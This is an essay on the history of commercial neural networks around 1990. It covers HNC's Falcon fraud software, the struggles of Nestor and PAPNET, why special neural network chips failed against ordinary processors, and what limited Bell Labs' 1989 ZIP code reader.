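When HNC released version 4.0 of Falcon, 16 of the 25 largest card issuers in the world used it, along with most of the top 50 in the United States, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*. HNC later extended the method to debit cards, cheques, medical insurance claims and telephone accounts, and by the end of 2000 more than 50 telephone companies were customers. HNC went public in 1995 at $7 a share. Some years later the shares were trading in the high $30s, according to American Banker's *True to Form, HNC Stays Ahead of the Game*, which suggested that the mystique of artificial intelligence might even be holding the price down.

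Fair, Isaac (the credit-scoring company now called FICO) agreed in 2002 to buy HNC with its own shares. Los Angeles Times' *Fair Isaac to Buy Rival HNC Software* put the price at about $706 million, while HNC's lawyers, Fenwick & West, gave $810 million. Most of the gap arises because Fair, Isaac's shares fell 10.3 per cent on the news. Before the fall, the same number of shares would have been worth about $787 million. Mind Matters' *The Man Behind the First Billion-Dollar AI Business* (2024) describes HNC as a billion-dollar business. The sale price was below $1 billion, although HNC's stock market value may have been higher at some earlier point.

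Falcon is still in use. Banking Day's *AI-Driven Defence* reports that it covers more than 4 billion payment cards and that over 10,000 financial institutions contribute data to it. The article also gives a 50 to 70 per cent reduction in fraud losses, but this is a seller's figure and hard to interpret, because banks introduced other protections over the same years. The purchases are stronger evidence that Falcon works, since dozens of large issuers, each with its own record of losses, chose to pay for it.

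HNC's success did little for the reputation of neural networks, perhaps because the company gradually stopped presenting itself as a neural network company. In 1993 it called itself "the world's leader in the application of neural networks". By the time of the sale, its lawyers were describing its products as "predictive software solutions". *If It Works, It's Not AI*, the title of a thesis on AI start-ups (Phillips, 1999), fits the case well. A count of the boom's survivors that includes only firms still calling themselves neural network companies will miss some of the most successful ones.

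### Nestor, first and second

Nestor was founded in 1975, long before HNC, and its founders included a Nobel laureate. Its first employee, the physicist Douglas Reilly, didn't arrive from Brown University until 1983. By the late 1980s, the company had loan software that the DARPA study counted among the four fielded systems.

Nestor never turned this into a profitable business. In the year to June 1991, it had revenue of $2.46 million and lost $1.05 million (Nestor, 1992). The next year revenue fell to $2.22 million and the loss rose to $1.81 million, or 82 cents for every dollar of revenue. In August 1992 the company raised $1.18 million from private investors, which would cover less than eight months of losses at that rate.

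Nestor had reputable customers. Fujitsu was putting Nestor's handwriting recognition into a pen-operated palm-top computer, Westinghouse was using Nestor's character reader in mail-sorting machines, and DARPA was paying the company to develop a chip with Intel. Nestor's president, David Fox, expected these products to produce "a growing stream of royalty revenue" once they reached the market. But although Nestor had done the technical work, it would earn well only if Fujitsu sold a lot of palm-tops and Westinghouse a lot of sorting machines, and it had little influence over either. It was also working on several problems with the staff and money of a very small company.

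About two years later Intel gave up its part in the chip, and Nestor gained the sole right to sell it. Tech Monitor reported at the time that Nestor had been developing neural networks for 19 years without ever making a profit. Its other products included a $2,500 program that read faxes, insurance claims and other hand-printed forms. Nestor hoped the chip would turn it from a research firm into one that sold products, and it expected to make a profit soon.

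Nestor also sold software for detecting card fraud, which allows an unusually direct comparison with HNC. In American Banker's *HNC Strikes Back in Legal Battle Over Neural Network Patent*, Gary Craft, an analyst at an online investment bank, said that Nestor had been the first to develop a neural network system but that HNC had been "more aggressive" in getting one to market. If Craft was right, both companies had picked a suitable problem, and HNC did better because it was better at selling its system, not because of the idea or the network.

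When HNC received a patent on fraud detection in October 1998, its rival Nestor sued, arguing that its own 1988 patent already covered the invention. According to another Tech Monitor report, Nestor also accused HNC in its complaint of holding a monopoly in the United States and keeping it through exclusive agreements and prices below cost. These are a competitor's accusations, but a fraud system does improve with the number of transactions it learns from, so the first company to sign up the big issuers has an advantage that is hard to overcome.

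HNC responded by suing Transaction Systems Architects, a payments software company that had invested $5 million in Nestor and resold its fraud software. After decades of licensing its technology to other manufacturers, Nestor moved into traffic enforcement. According to Zonebourse's *Relations actives*, its main product became CrossingGuard, a video system that predicts when a driver is about to run a red light, records the offence and manages the whole fining process.

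### Neuromedical Systems and the second look

Neuromedical Systems also sold a complete product for one problem, and it had far more money than Nestor. Its founder, Mark Rutenberg, managed and marketed defence programmes from 1980 to 1988. He invented its only product, the PAPNET Testing System, in 1987 and started Neuromedical Systems the following year, according to the company's *Prospectus Supplement No. 6* (1997). Two employees of the investment bank Goldman Sachs sat on its board.

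PAPNET examined Pap smears, which are samples of cells from the cervix that a laboratory technician searches under a microscope for early signs of cancer. American laboratories handled over 50 million of them a year. According to NetMed's *Form 10-K* (1999), technicians make mistakes because a seriously abnormal slide may contain fewer than a dozen abnormal cells among hundreds of thousands of normal ones. Published studies had found that technicians missed between 10 and 40 per cent of abnormal slides. PAPNET scanned the slide and produced images for a trained technician to judge, so a person made the final decision, as with Falcon.

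The company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration in September 1994. The FDA approved PAPNET on 8 November 1995, but only for checking slides that a technician had already judged negative. Sales began on 1 December. The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems' Launching PAPNET Analyzer Dec. 1* reported that the company charged laboratories $18 a slide and expected patients to pay $35.

Neuromedical offered its shares to the public the same month, hoping to raise $75.1 million after costs. In Vivo's *Demise of a Wall Street Star* calls this the most successful share offering of 1995 by a diagnostics company and puts Neuromedical's valuation at $400 million. The share price reached $24 in January 1996, which valued the company's approximately 29 million shares at almost $700 million.

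Its sales were tiny by comparison. Neuromedical Systems' *Form 10-Q* (1996) shows revenue of $1.67 million for the first half of 1996 and a net loss of $14.2 million. Slide processing and other direct costs were $3.62 million, more than twice revenue, because the company had built scanning centres in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong that were mostly idle. Marketing cost $7.37 million. By the end of June, 138 sites could offer the test, but few patients were getting it. Second-quarter revenue was $1.02 million, which would be about 56,000 slides worldwide at $18 each. American laboratories alone examined more than 12 million slides that quarter.

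The company still had $95.8 million in the bank and planned to advertise directly to women. Its new managers later admitted two mistakes to The Dark Report (1998), a newsletter for laboratory executives. The company's advertisements had dwelt on the dangers of the ordinary test, which annoyed doctors, whose cooperation it needed. It had also required laboratories to post their slides to a scanning centre and wait for them to come back, which laboratories disliked. By February 1998 the shares were below $3.

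A deeper problem was that the FDA had approved PAPNET as a second check, which could not save a laboratory any work. The laboratory still paid a technician to examine every slide, and then paid Neuromedical as well. The benefit went to the patient whose cancer was caught early, and perhaps to whoever would have paid for her treatment, whereas a bank that paid for Falcon kept the savings itself. Medicare and many private insurers refused to cover PAPNET or paid very little towards it, which NetMed named as a key reason for the slow growth in sales.

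The size of the benefit was also unclear. NetMed said PAPNET improved detection by up to 30 per cent. *PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears* (O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues, 1998) tested the system on 5,478 smears from Air Force clinics that technicians had already passed as normal or as showing only benign changes. PAPNET selected 1,614 (29 per cent) for another look under the microscope. After further review, a panel of experts reclassified six as containing atypical cells, a finding too uncertain to count as a precancerous change. One of the six patients later proved to have a mild abnormality.

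They put the cost of each extra diagnosis at between $5,825 and $33,781. The lower figure corresponds to an extra $6.38 a slide, the difference between the $9.38 that PAPNET cost in this study and the $3 that a technician cost, according to a news report that The Dark Report reprinted. The higher figure corresponds to $37 a slide, close to the price for patients. Both figures are high because 5,478 women had to be tested with PAPNET for six of them to get a different result.

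The study doesn't show that the network performed poorly, because a second check will find few errors in a laboratory that misses very little. Alan Garber, a doctor and economist who had no part in the research, said the system might be better value elsewhere. But the study gave laboratories that were already reluctant to spend the money a good reason not to, and newspapers across the United States reported it.

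The solution was to have the machine read slides first, which would save technicians' time. Neuromedical decided in late 1997 to seek approval for this and expected to have it by the end of 1999. NeoPath, a competitor, asked the FDA to let laboratories file up to a quarter of their slides based on its AutoPap machine's reading alone, and it won approval for partial first screening in 1998. A third company, Cytyc, sold a better method of preparing the slides and left the reading to people. Citeline's *Progress in Cervical Cancer Screening* judged that Cytyc's approach was the most successful of the three.

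Neuromedical Systems ran out of money. On 25 March 1999 a competitor, AutoCyte, agreed to buy the company's patents, data and legal claims for $4 million in cash and 1.4 million AutoCyte shares (*Asset Purchase Agreement*, 1999). Neuromedical announced its bankruptcy the next day. In Vivo valued the deal at about $12 million and reported that NeoPath would pay roughly half in return for a share of the assets. Neuromedical had been suing NeoPath for patent infringement, so NeoPath was paying to end the lawsuit as well as to get the technology.

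In January 2004 a medical journal published a randomised trial of PAPNET as a first reader, a use that Neuromedical went out of business before it could sell in the United States. According to AAFP's summary, *PAPNET vs. Manual Reading of Pap Smears*, the system was as accurate as people reading the slides by hand, and laboratories should choose between them on cost.

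## Why did special neural network chips fail to find a market?

During the boom, some companies sold chips designed to run neural networks. The case for them looked strong because an ordinary processor worked through the connections into a layer one by one. Those connections do not depend on each other, so a suitable chip could compute them all at once.

The neural network applications that the DARPA study surveyed in 1988 all ran on existing machines. Bell Labs' *Hardware Implementations of Neural Network Models* (1989) still concluded that special hardware "must be built" because simulated networks were too slow for most applications. Dan Hammerstrom, who founded the chip company Adaptive Solutions in Oregon in 1988, gave an example of the problem in Naval Research Reviews' *Science to Applications* (1995). If 100,000 units all connect to each other, the network has about 10 billion connections.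 A workstation that computes 10 million of them a second needs almost 17 minutes for one pass, and speech recognition needs several passes a second. However, hardly anybody was trying to sell a network that large.

### Charge, arithmetic and light

An analog chip represents numbers as voltages and currents and uses the physics of its circuits to do arithmetic. The current through a component equals the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance, which measures how easily current passes. If the voltage represents an input and the conductance represents a weight, the current is their product. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, which gives the weighted sum. For example, inputs of 1 and 2 volts, through conductances of 3 and 1 microsiemens, give 3 + 2 = 5 microamps.

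Intel announced the best-known chip of this kind, ETANN (Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network), in 1989. It had 64 units and 10,240 weights, and it stored each weight as charge trapped inside a transistor, so the weights remained when the power was off. Mark Holler, who had helped create ETANN at Intel, put its speed at 2 billion interconnects per second and its price at $940 in his review *VLSI Implementations of Learning and Memory Systems*, from around the start of 1991.

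Analog arithmetic is fast but imprecise. ETANN's weights were accurate to about 6 bits, or 64 levels. If the weights range from −1 to 1, the levels are about 0.03 apart, so a correction of 0.001 from backpropagation is lost to rounding. *Artificial neural networks in hardware* (Misra and Saha, 2010) cites a statistical study which found that backpropagation might need at least 12 bits, and that 16 were enough. ETANN's users therefore trained the network on a separate computer and then set the weights on the chip. The training also had to compensate for small differences between the chips' circuits, so a manufacturer could not count on one set of weights working in every chip.

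Joel Davis of the Office of Naval Research, who edited the *Science to Applications* issue, wrote that analog networks were hard to mass-produce and hard to keep working over a range of temperatures and voltages. The Caltech engineer Carver Mead and the microprocessor designer Federico Faggin founded Synaptics in 1986 to build analog neural chips, but the company eventually became known for its laptop touchpads.

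Digital chips avoided these problems by putting many small, simple processors side by side. Adaptive Solutions' design, CNAPS, had 64 on a chip. Each processor held the weights of one or more units in its own memory, and a shared wire sent every processor the same input at the same moment. Take a network with 256 inputs, 128 hidden units and 64 outputs, running on a CNAPS machine with 256 processors:

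1. The machine broadcasts the 256 inputs one at a time. At each step, 128 processors multiply the input by their own weight and add the result to a running total.
2. It broadcasts the 128 hidden units' outputs in the same way, while 64 processors compute the output units.
3. The 64 output units send out their results in turn.

That makes 448 steps for 40,960 connections, about 91 times fewer than one connection per step.

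The memory had to be on the chip because 64 processors together could need 3.2 billion bytes a second, more than separate memory chips could supply at a reasonable cost. Putting it there limited the size of the network. Each processor had 4 kilobytes, and training took 6 bytes per connection, so a machine with 256 processors could train about 160,000 connections. The Siemens design behind the Synapse-1 computer kept the weights in external memory and used each one several times after fetching it. Hammerstrom, a competitor, thought this was efficient for weighted sums but less flexible.

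Optical devices used light instead of electric current. A beam passed through a film or hologram whose transparency at each point represented a weight, and a detector added up the light that reached it. Light beams can cross without disturbing each other, so these devices didn't need a wire between every pair of units. Hughes Research Laboratories presented the approach to MIT Lincoln Laboratory on the first day of the DARPA study, but optical networks remained laboratory equipment.

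Comparing such different machines by interconnects per second could mislead buyers. *Analog CMOS Neural Network with 32k Connections and a Programmable Architecture* (1990) describes a Bell Labs research chip that computed over 100 billion interconnects per second, fifty times as many as ETANN, but its connections were binary. Misra and Saha describe a fairer measure that multiplies the speed by the number of bits per input and by the number of bits per weight.

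| Machine | Interconnects per second | Bits (input × weight) | Speed × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs research chip, 1990 | 100 billion | 1 × 1 | 100 billion |
| Intel ETANN, 1989 | 2 billion | 6 × 6 | 72 billion |
| CNAPS system (four chips), 1991 | 5.12 billion | 8 × 16 | 655 billion |

### The race against ordinary processors

Intel introduced the 80486, a faster ordinary processor for personal computers, in the same year that it announced ETANN. If ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months and a special chip doesn't improve, a special chip that starts out L times as fast will be L × 2^(−t/1.5) times as fast after t years. A tenfold lead would disappear in 1.5 × log₂10 years, or just under five.

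The five years begin when the designers settle the chip's design, long before customers can buy it. If it takes three years to design and manufacture the chip and write its software, ordinary processors have become four times faster by the time it goes on sale.

| Lead when design begins | Lead when sales begin | Years left before the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 2 |
| 100 times | 25 times | 7 |
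| 1,000 times | 250 times | 12 |

Hammerstrom wanted CNAPS to give about 100 times better value than the fastest ordinary processors. His company promised more. *Adaptive Solutions Announces CNAPS System* (Haynes, 1991) said the $55,000 machine would speed up learning a thousandfold and train NETtalk in six seconds, compared with more than four hours on a Sun workstation.

Steady progress in digital technology made a chip with a tenfold lead a poor investment. Alspector and Dietterich name ETANN as one of the chips that this progress superseded. But a thousandfold lead should have lasted into the next century, so CNAPS would have had plenty of time to find buyers if customers had gained as much as the advertised figures suggested.

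### Faster than the job required

Customers gained much less. In the worked example above, at most half of the 256 processors are busy at any moment, and the machine achieves a little over a third of its peak speed. Smaller networks do worse. *Special-purpose digital hardware for neural networks*, a 1996 survey, included a test of a small network on two machines then on the market. Misra and Saha report that most training times were longer than an ordinary workstation's, or only moderately shorter. A small network is the least favourable test for a parallel machine, but most people's networks were small.

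The network was also only one part of a product. A program that reads forms has to scan the page, find the writing and separate the characters before a network can classify any of them. By Amdahl's law, a chip that does a fraction p of the work s times as fast speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). Hammerstrom compared a chip that does 80 per cent of the work 20 times as fast with one that does 20 per cent of the work 1,000 times as fast. The first makes the whole job about 4.2 times as fast, and the second only 1.25 times. He used this to argue for a flexible chip like his own, but it is also an argument against buying any neural network chip unless the network takes up most of the computing time.

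The Ni1000, which Intel developed with Nestor, was far faster than the market needed. It stored up to 1,024 typical examples and used 512 parallel circuits to measure how close each new input was to them, so users could train it simply by showing it labelled patterns. Its makers said it could classify at least 32,000 patterns a second. An editor's note beside their article estimated that it would read 5,000 to 10,000 handwritten characters a second, compared with about 30 for a fast 486.

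One customer put the Ni1000 into a machine that read postal codes on up to 50,000 envelopes an hour. In a test on Canadian mail it was 99.7 per cent accurate. A Canadian code has six characters, so the machine needed to read at most about 83 characters a second. The chip could in theory classify 143,000 a second, some 1,700 times as many. Three ordinary 486s, each reading 30 characters a second, would have been enough. This comparison is rough because the 486 figure is for handwriting and the envelopes were printed, but printed characters are generally easier to read.

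In 1991, Holler argued that the chips stored too few weights for their speed. He estimated that the brain uses each of its weights about 100 times a second, while ETANN could use each of its weights 195,000 times a second. For speech and vision, he wanted a machine with half ETANN's speed and about a thousand times as many weights. He compared the chips of the day to slugs crawling at the speed of sound, and thought they were "unlikely to make VLSI neural networks a big business any time soon". (VLSI means putting very many transistors on one chip.) None of the nine designs he reviewed had yet proved itself in a real application. His doubts are strong evidence because he worked for the company selling one of those designs.

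WikiChip describes Intel's ETANN as the first successful commercial neural network chip, which overstates its success. According to the Computer History Museum, there was at least one attempt to build a missile seeker around it, but the columnist John Dvorak wrote at the time that "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing."

Adaptive Solutions had similar trouble. The firm making its CNAPS chip went out of business in 1991, which delayed the launch by some weeks. Tech Monitor later reported that the company was "still in great need of applications" and had bought a stake in a French firm, Mimetics, which would convert its character-reading software to run on CNAPS. Physicists on the H1 experiment, who needed answers very quickly, used CNAPS boards to help decide which particle collisions to record, but there were few experiments like it. By 1995 the applications also included medical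 imaging and speeding up the photo editor Photoshop, so the company was selling CNAPS partly as an image processor.

Weak sales made it harder for special chips to stay ahead of ordinary processors. Henry's progress report to the Pentagon, *High Performance Hardware and Software for Pattern Recognition and Image Processing*, records that the first samples of the next CNAPS chip arrived in the summer of 1996, about five and a half years after the company's partner had released details of the original. A $2.0 million Pentagon contract paid for part of the design. Over those five and a half years, ordinary processors would have become almost 13 times faster if their speed doubled every 18 months. Looking back on the period in *Neural Networks in Hardware*, Lindsey found that software on ordinary computers had achieved great success in a number of applications, while special hardware had "only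 modest commercial success".

### How graphics processors avoided the trap

A graphics processor does the same simple arithmetic on many points of an image at once, much as CNAPS did for the units of a network. Graphics processors were developed for computer games. Players wanted better pictures and paid for a new generation of chips every few years, according to Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*. Neural network researchers could therefore buy a parallel machine whose development gamers had already funded. Because graphics processors improved along with ordinary processors, they stayed ahead of them.

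Graphics cards were also programmable, though not easily at first. Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, spent many nights working out how to fit a large network onto two of them. The resulting network, AlexNet, won the 2012 image-recognition contest. Krizhevsky could try one design after another because he could change the network by changing a program. A company that builds a fixed method into a chip has to guess which method people will want in three years.

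By then researchers had networks that needed the speed. Training AlexNet on 1.2 million images took six days. On hardware a tenth as fast, it would have taken two months, and few people can develop a method if they have to wait that long for each result. The two cards had 6 gigabytes of memory between them, about 6,000 times as much as the processors in the $55,000 CNAPS machine. Faster chips were available in 1991, but researchers didn't yet have the data or the large networks that would have justified them.

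### Today's special chips

Graphics processors have since become neural network chips. Mead notes that Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, uses nearly half its main processing area for the kind of arithmetic that networks perform. Google, Amazon, Meta and Intel have all designed their own neural network chips.

Google built its own chip for different reasons from the companies of 1990. In 2013 it calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as many data centres to run the networks behind it. Its chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, was working by 2015, and Google reported that it performed 30 to 80 times as many operations for the same energy as the processors and graphics chips of the time. Adaptive Solutions had built a chip before looking for applications, whereas Google already had the application, the software and the electricity bill when it started,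 and did not have to persuade anyone else to buy the chip.

Competition from ordinary processors has also weakened. Hammerstrom, writing in Alspector and Dietterich's history, argues that when moving to the next manufacturing process doubled performance for the price, there was little reason to invent a new design. As that progress slows, a specialized design keeps its advantage longer.

Smaller companies without a large customer still face the old risks, and now also have to compete with graphics processors. Flex Logix announced its InferX X1 chip in April 2019 and had it in production in November 2021. At the pace of the 1990s, a chip would lose about 70 per cent of its lead in that time. Jon Peddie Research's *Flex Logix took eFPGA wiring into AI inference* cites an estimate of $4.5 million in annual revenue for the company, which had raised $82 million.

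Analog chips have also returned, mainly to save power. Mead calculates that an analog chip could run a trained network on as little as a ten-thousandth of the power a digital chip needs, although nobody has shown this for a large network, and the old problems of noise and uneven transistors remain. POLYN Technology says its first analog chip works as designed and processes sensor signals on microwatts, according to Electronics Media's *POLYN Technology Announces First Silicon-Implemented NASP Chip*. If so, the chip could run all the time in a small battery-powered device, where a graphics processor would use too much power however fast it became.

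## What could a network of 1990 do, and what held it back?

In 1989 seven researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories published the design of a network that read handwritten digits from US ZIP codes. It was one of the most capable networks of its time. They reported its size, training data, running time and error rate, so we can work out which limits of the period held it back and which did not yet matter.

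### Reading a ZIP code

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained on 7,291 handwritten digits and tested on another 2,007. The US Postal Service supplied all 9,298 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Its contractors had already found the ZIP code on each envelope and cut it into separate digits, which is a hard problem in itself. The researchers shrank each digit to 16 by 16 pixels and gave the network ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

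If every hidden unit connects to every pixel, a network has to learn to recognise a vertical stroke separately in each place one can occur. The group avoided this by making many units share the same weights. In the first hidden layer, each unit looks at a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. If a unit's weights are positive on the left of the patch and negative on the right, it responds to a vertical edge. Another 63 units apply the same 25 weights to other patches, each two pixels from the next. Together they make an 8 by 8 map of where vertical edges occur. If the digit moves two pixels to the right, its pattern on the map moves one place to the right, and later layers can still recognise it.

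The first layer has 12 such maps, each with its own 25 weights. Backpropagation trains them by calculating the change each connection would need on its own, then adding up the changes for all connections that share a weight. The second layer processes the first layer's maps in the same way that the first layer processes the image, so its units can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Researchers call this design a convolutional network.

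| Layer | Units | Connections | Separate weights to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (12 maps of 8 × 8) | 768 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| Second hidden layer (12 maps of 4 × 4) | 192 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Third hidden layer | 30 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output | 10 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64,660 | 9,760 |

(The counts include one adjustable threshold for each unit.)

After 23 passes through the training digits, the network got 10 of them wrong. On the test digits it made 102 mistakes, an error rate of 5.0 per cent. LeCun and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with 40 hidden units, each connected to every pixel, and it got 8.1 per cent wrong. They thought sharing weights helped largely because it left fewer to learn. But the ordinary network had 10,690 weights, only about a tenth more than the convolutional one, so most of the gain in this comparison probably came from how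 the weights were arranged.

A machine that misreads 5 per cent of digits reads only about 77 per cent of five-digit ZIP codes entirely correctly (0.95 to the fifth power). When the network rejected the 12.1 per cent of digits on which its two most active outputs were closest, its error rate on the rest fell to 1 per cent. At that setting it would accept about 52 per cent of whole codes and read 95 per cent of those correctly. These estimates treat the five digits as independent. In practice an untidy writer tends to spoil several digits of the same code, so the network would accept more than 52 per cent of codes.

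The group soon improved the design. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues reported an error rate of 3.4 per cent in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, but they had added 700 printed digits to the test, on which the network made no mistakes. On the handwritten digits alone the rate was about 4.6 per cent, only slightly better than before. About half the mistakes came from digits badly cut apart and another quarter from wrong labels in the test set, and a better network could have done little about most of these.

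The finished system needed people too. In *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996*, Law reports that a Bell Labs researcher told a newspaper in 1993 that the system could read about three-quarters of handwritten ZIP codes and sent the rest to a person. Law argues that the group's talk of brains and perception hid the work of the people who cut up the images, prepared them and corrected the machine's errors. This criticism fits the press coverage better than the 1989 article, which said that contractors had cut up the images and that this was very hard, though it also called the preparation of the images "minimal".

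### Three days on a workstation

The network takes one multiply-and-add step per connection to read a digit and about three to learn from one, because training also has to pass the errors back and work out the weight changes. The whole run therefore cost about

64,660 connections × 7,291 digits × 23 passes × 3 ≈ 32.5 billion multiply-and-add steps.

Training took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, at about 125,000 steps a second. The DARPA study had reported 250,000 interconnects per second for an older Sun. The lower figure leaves out the tests the group ran on all 9,298 digits after every pass, and counting them raises it to about 179,000. The rest of the gap may be due to the use of a general-purpose simulator.

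Faster machines were available. The group ran the trained network on a standard signal-processing chip on a board in a personal computer. The chip had a peak speed of 12.5 million steps a second. In use, it read more than 30 prepared digits a second, which meant processing about 2 million connections a second. At that rate, the training would have taken under five hours. The Cray supercomputer in the DARPA study's chart, at 50 million connections a second, could have done it in about 11 minutes. A lack of computing power did not stop anyone in 1989 from building a good digit reader, and a faster machine would not have fixed the badly cut digits.

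### From envelopes to cheques

Banks had a similar problem and, like the issuers who bought HNC's fraud software, could pass difficult cases to their staff. A cheque reader was worth buying once it could read half of all cheques with less than 1 per cent error. The system that LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, describe was one of the first to reach that level on a realistic mixture of personal and business cheques. It works in four steps:

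1. It looks for places where the amount in figures might be. This is difficult on business cheques, which have no standard layout and carry other numbers, such as the date.
2. It cuts the writing into pieces in many alternative ways, because it cannot yet tell where one digit ends and the next begins.
3. A convolutional network called LeNet-5 scores each piece as one of 95 characters or as rubbish.
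4. It discards every string that could not be an amount of money and chooses the best-scoring string that remains.

The system rejects a cheque if its confidence in the answer is too low. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82 per cent correctly, got 1 per cent wrong and rejected 17 per cent. The group's previous system had rejected 31 per cent with the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues attributed the improvement to a larger network with more training data, and to two changes outside the network: better use of the rules for writing amounts, and a design that made the parts easy to test and adjust.

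The system won an independent comparison in 1995, and the cash-machine maker NCR built it into its cheque readers, which banks in the United States began using in June 1996. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio wrote in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* that the system was reading millions of cheques a month. The 1998 article gives millions a month in one place and millions a day in others, perhaps because use was growing as the group wrote it. At its peak the system read more than 10 per cent of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

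A neural network of the 1990s could do a narrow job on an industrial scale. But LeCun and others got poor results when they tried larger, more complicated images.

### Too few sums and too few examples

A photograph has many more pixels than a digit, and a useful program has to distinguish many more than ten kinds of thing. Both require a larger network, and a larger network needs more examples. The computation needed for training grows with the size of the network multiplied by the number of examples.

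AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, had 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million images. Even if each weight were used only once per image, one pass through the images would take 216 trillion steps. The true figure is much higher, because shared weights are used many times. At the speed of the 1989 training run, those 216 trillion steps would have taken about 55 years. The Cray would have needed 50 days, and more than three years for 23 passes.

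Slow machines also limited how much a researcher could learn about building networks. The 1989 article mentions a speech network with 18,000 connections that took 18 days to train on a small supercomputer. At that rate, a researcher could try at most about 20 designs a year.

Training examples were even harder to get than computing time. Digits were easier to get than most, because the Postal Service handled huge numbers of them and had good reason to help. For later experiments LeCun's group assembled 60,000 training digits written by census employees and high-school students, and the cheque reader's network began its training with 500,000 images of characters. When the group trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, then 30,000, then 60,000 digits, its error rate on new digits fell each time and showed no sign of levelling off. With all 60,000, it misread 0.95 per cent of new digits. Adding 540,000 slightly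 stretched, squeezed and slanted copies of the training digits reduced this to 0.8 per cent.

Nobody had a comparable stock of labelled photographs. Even plain text was scarce before the web. IBM's speech researchers found their largest supply, 100 million words, in legal documents that the company had typed into its computers while defending itself against antitrust suits, according to Communications of the ACM.

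### The shrinking gradient

Adding layers created another difficulty. As the error signal travels back through the network, backpropagation multiplies it at each unit by a weight and by o(1 − o), the slope of the unit's S-shaped curve at output o. This slope is at most 0.25, when o is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 when o is 0.9.

In a chain of units, one per layer, with weights near 1, each layer leaves at most a quarter of the signal. After three layers at most 1/64 remains, after five about a thousandth, and after ten about a millionth. The last layers learn at a normal speed, but the first layers' weights hardly move from their random starting values, so those layers pass on a scrambled version of the input. Weights above 4 could make the signal grow, but large weights tend to push a unit's output towards 0 or 1, where the slope is close to zero. Real layers have many units and many paths back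 through them, so the amount lost varies, but the product of many small numbers is still usually tiny.

The problem is worst in recurrent networks, which feed their units' outputs back in as inputs at the next time step. They suit speech and other sequences because they can carry information forward. Backpropagation treats each time step as another layer, so learning to connect a word to one spoken 100 steps earlier means sending the error back through 100 layers.

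Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed this in his diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (June 1991). The thesis was in German, which probably slowed its spread. In a later English article, *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, Hochreiter explained that recurrent networks can in principle store what they need, but take far too long to train because the error fades on its way back. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi reached a similar conclusion in a 1994 article. They found that if a recurrent network holds information steadily enough to resist noise, the error signal from much later events fades, so the network cannot easily learn what to hold. SuperDataScience's *The Vanishing Gradient Problem* lists the thesis and the 1994 article among the main works on the subject.

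Hochreiter (1997) offered a remedy called long short-term memory, which he developed with his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber. It adds units that pass the error back without enlarging or shrinking it. A network with these units could connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

Shrinking gradients cannot explain why most products of the boom disappointed, because the usual network had one hidden layer and lost little of its signal. The ZIP code network had only three hidden layers, and its units used a different, steeper S-shaped curve. But anyone who added many more layers to improve a network would have seen it get worse for no obvious reason.

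### Knowing how

Success also depended on details that few people knew. If the starting weights are too small, the error signals are tiny and the network barely learns. Weights that are too large have the same effect, because they put the units on the flat ends of their curves. LeCun's group chose each starting weight at random from a range that narrowed as a unit's number of inputs grew, roughly −0.1 to 0.1 for a unit with 25 inputs and −0.01 to 0.01 for one with 200. The group also set its targets short of the curve's flat ends, because training units toward values they could never reach would make the weights grow forever.

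Another choice was when to change the weights. A program can average the errors over all the examples and then make one change, or it can make a small change after every example. The 1998 article illustrates the difference with a training set that contains every example twice. Averaging then takes twice the work to produce the same change, while changing the weights after each example makes two rounds of progress. Real data contains many near-repetitions, so the second method can be many times faster. Yet many articles of the period recommended elaborate alternatives that LeCun and colleagues considered unsuitable for large networks and large data sets.

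An engineer who bought a development kit in 1990 had little of this knowledge. The error stops falling both when the starting range is badly chosen and when no network can learn the task, so the two cases were hard to tell apart. Some customers must have given up on problems that the Bell Labs group could have solved, though nobody can say how many.

### The same network in 2022

In March 2022 the deep learning researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network to see how much three decades of progress would have helped it. The original digits appear to be lost, so he took digits from the group's later collection, shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels, and made training and test sets the same size as the originals.

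The published description was not quite enough to work from. It omitted how the group had connected the first two layers, so Karpathy had to guess. He also suspected that the formula for the starting weights was missing a square root. He was probably wrong, since the 1998 article describes dividing by the number of inputs, not its square root, because neighbouring inputs tend to rise and fall together. Readers in 1989 must have found the description hard to work from too, since even an expert with the article in front of him could not be sure of the details.

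| Version of the network | Training digits | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 82 |
| Plus a newer measure of error | 7,291 | 87 |
| Plus a newer method of adjusting the weights | 7,291 | 72 |
| Plus shifting the images by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 43 |
| Plus dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 32 |
| Karpathy's copy with more data | 50,000 | 54 |
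| All the newer methods with more data | 50,000 | 24 |

The newer methods alone removed 50 of the copy's 82 mistakes, and seven times as much data alone removed 28. Together they removed 58. The gains overlap because both mainly keep the network from memorising its training digits, so that it learns what the digits have in common.

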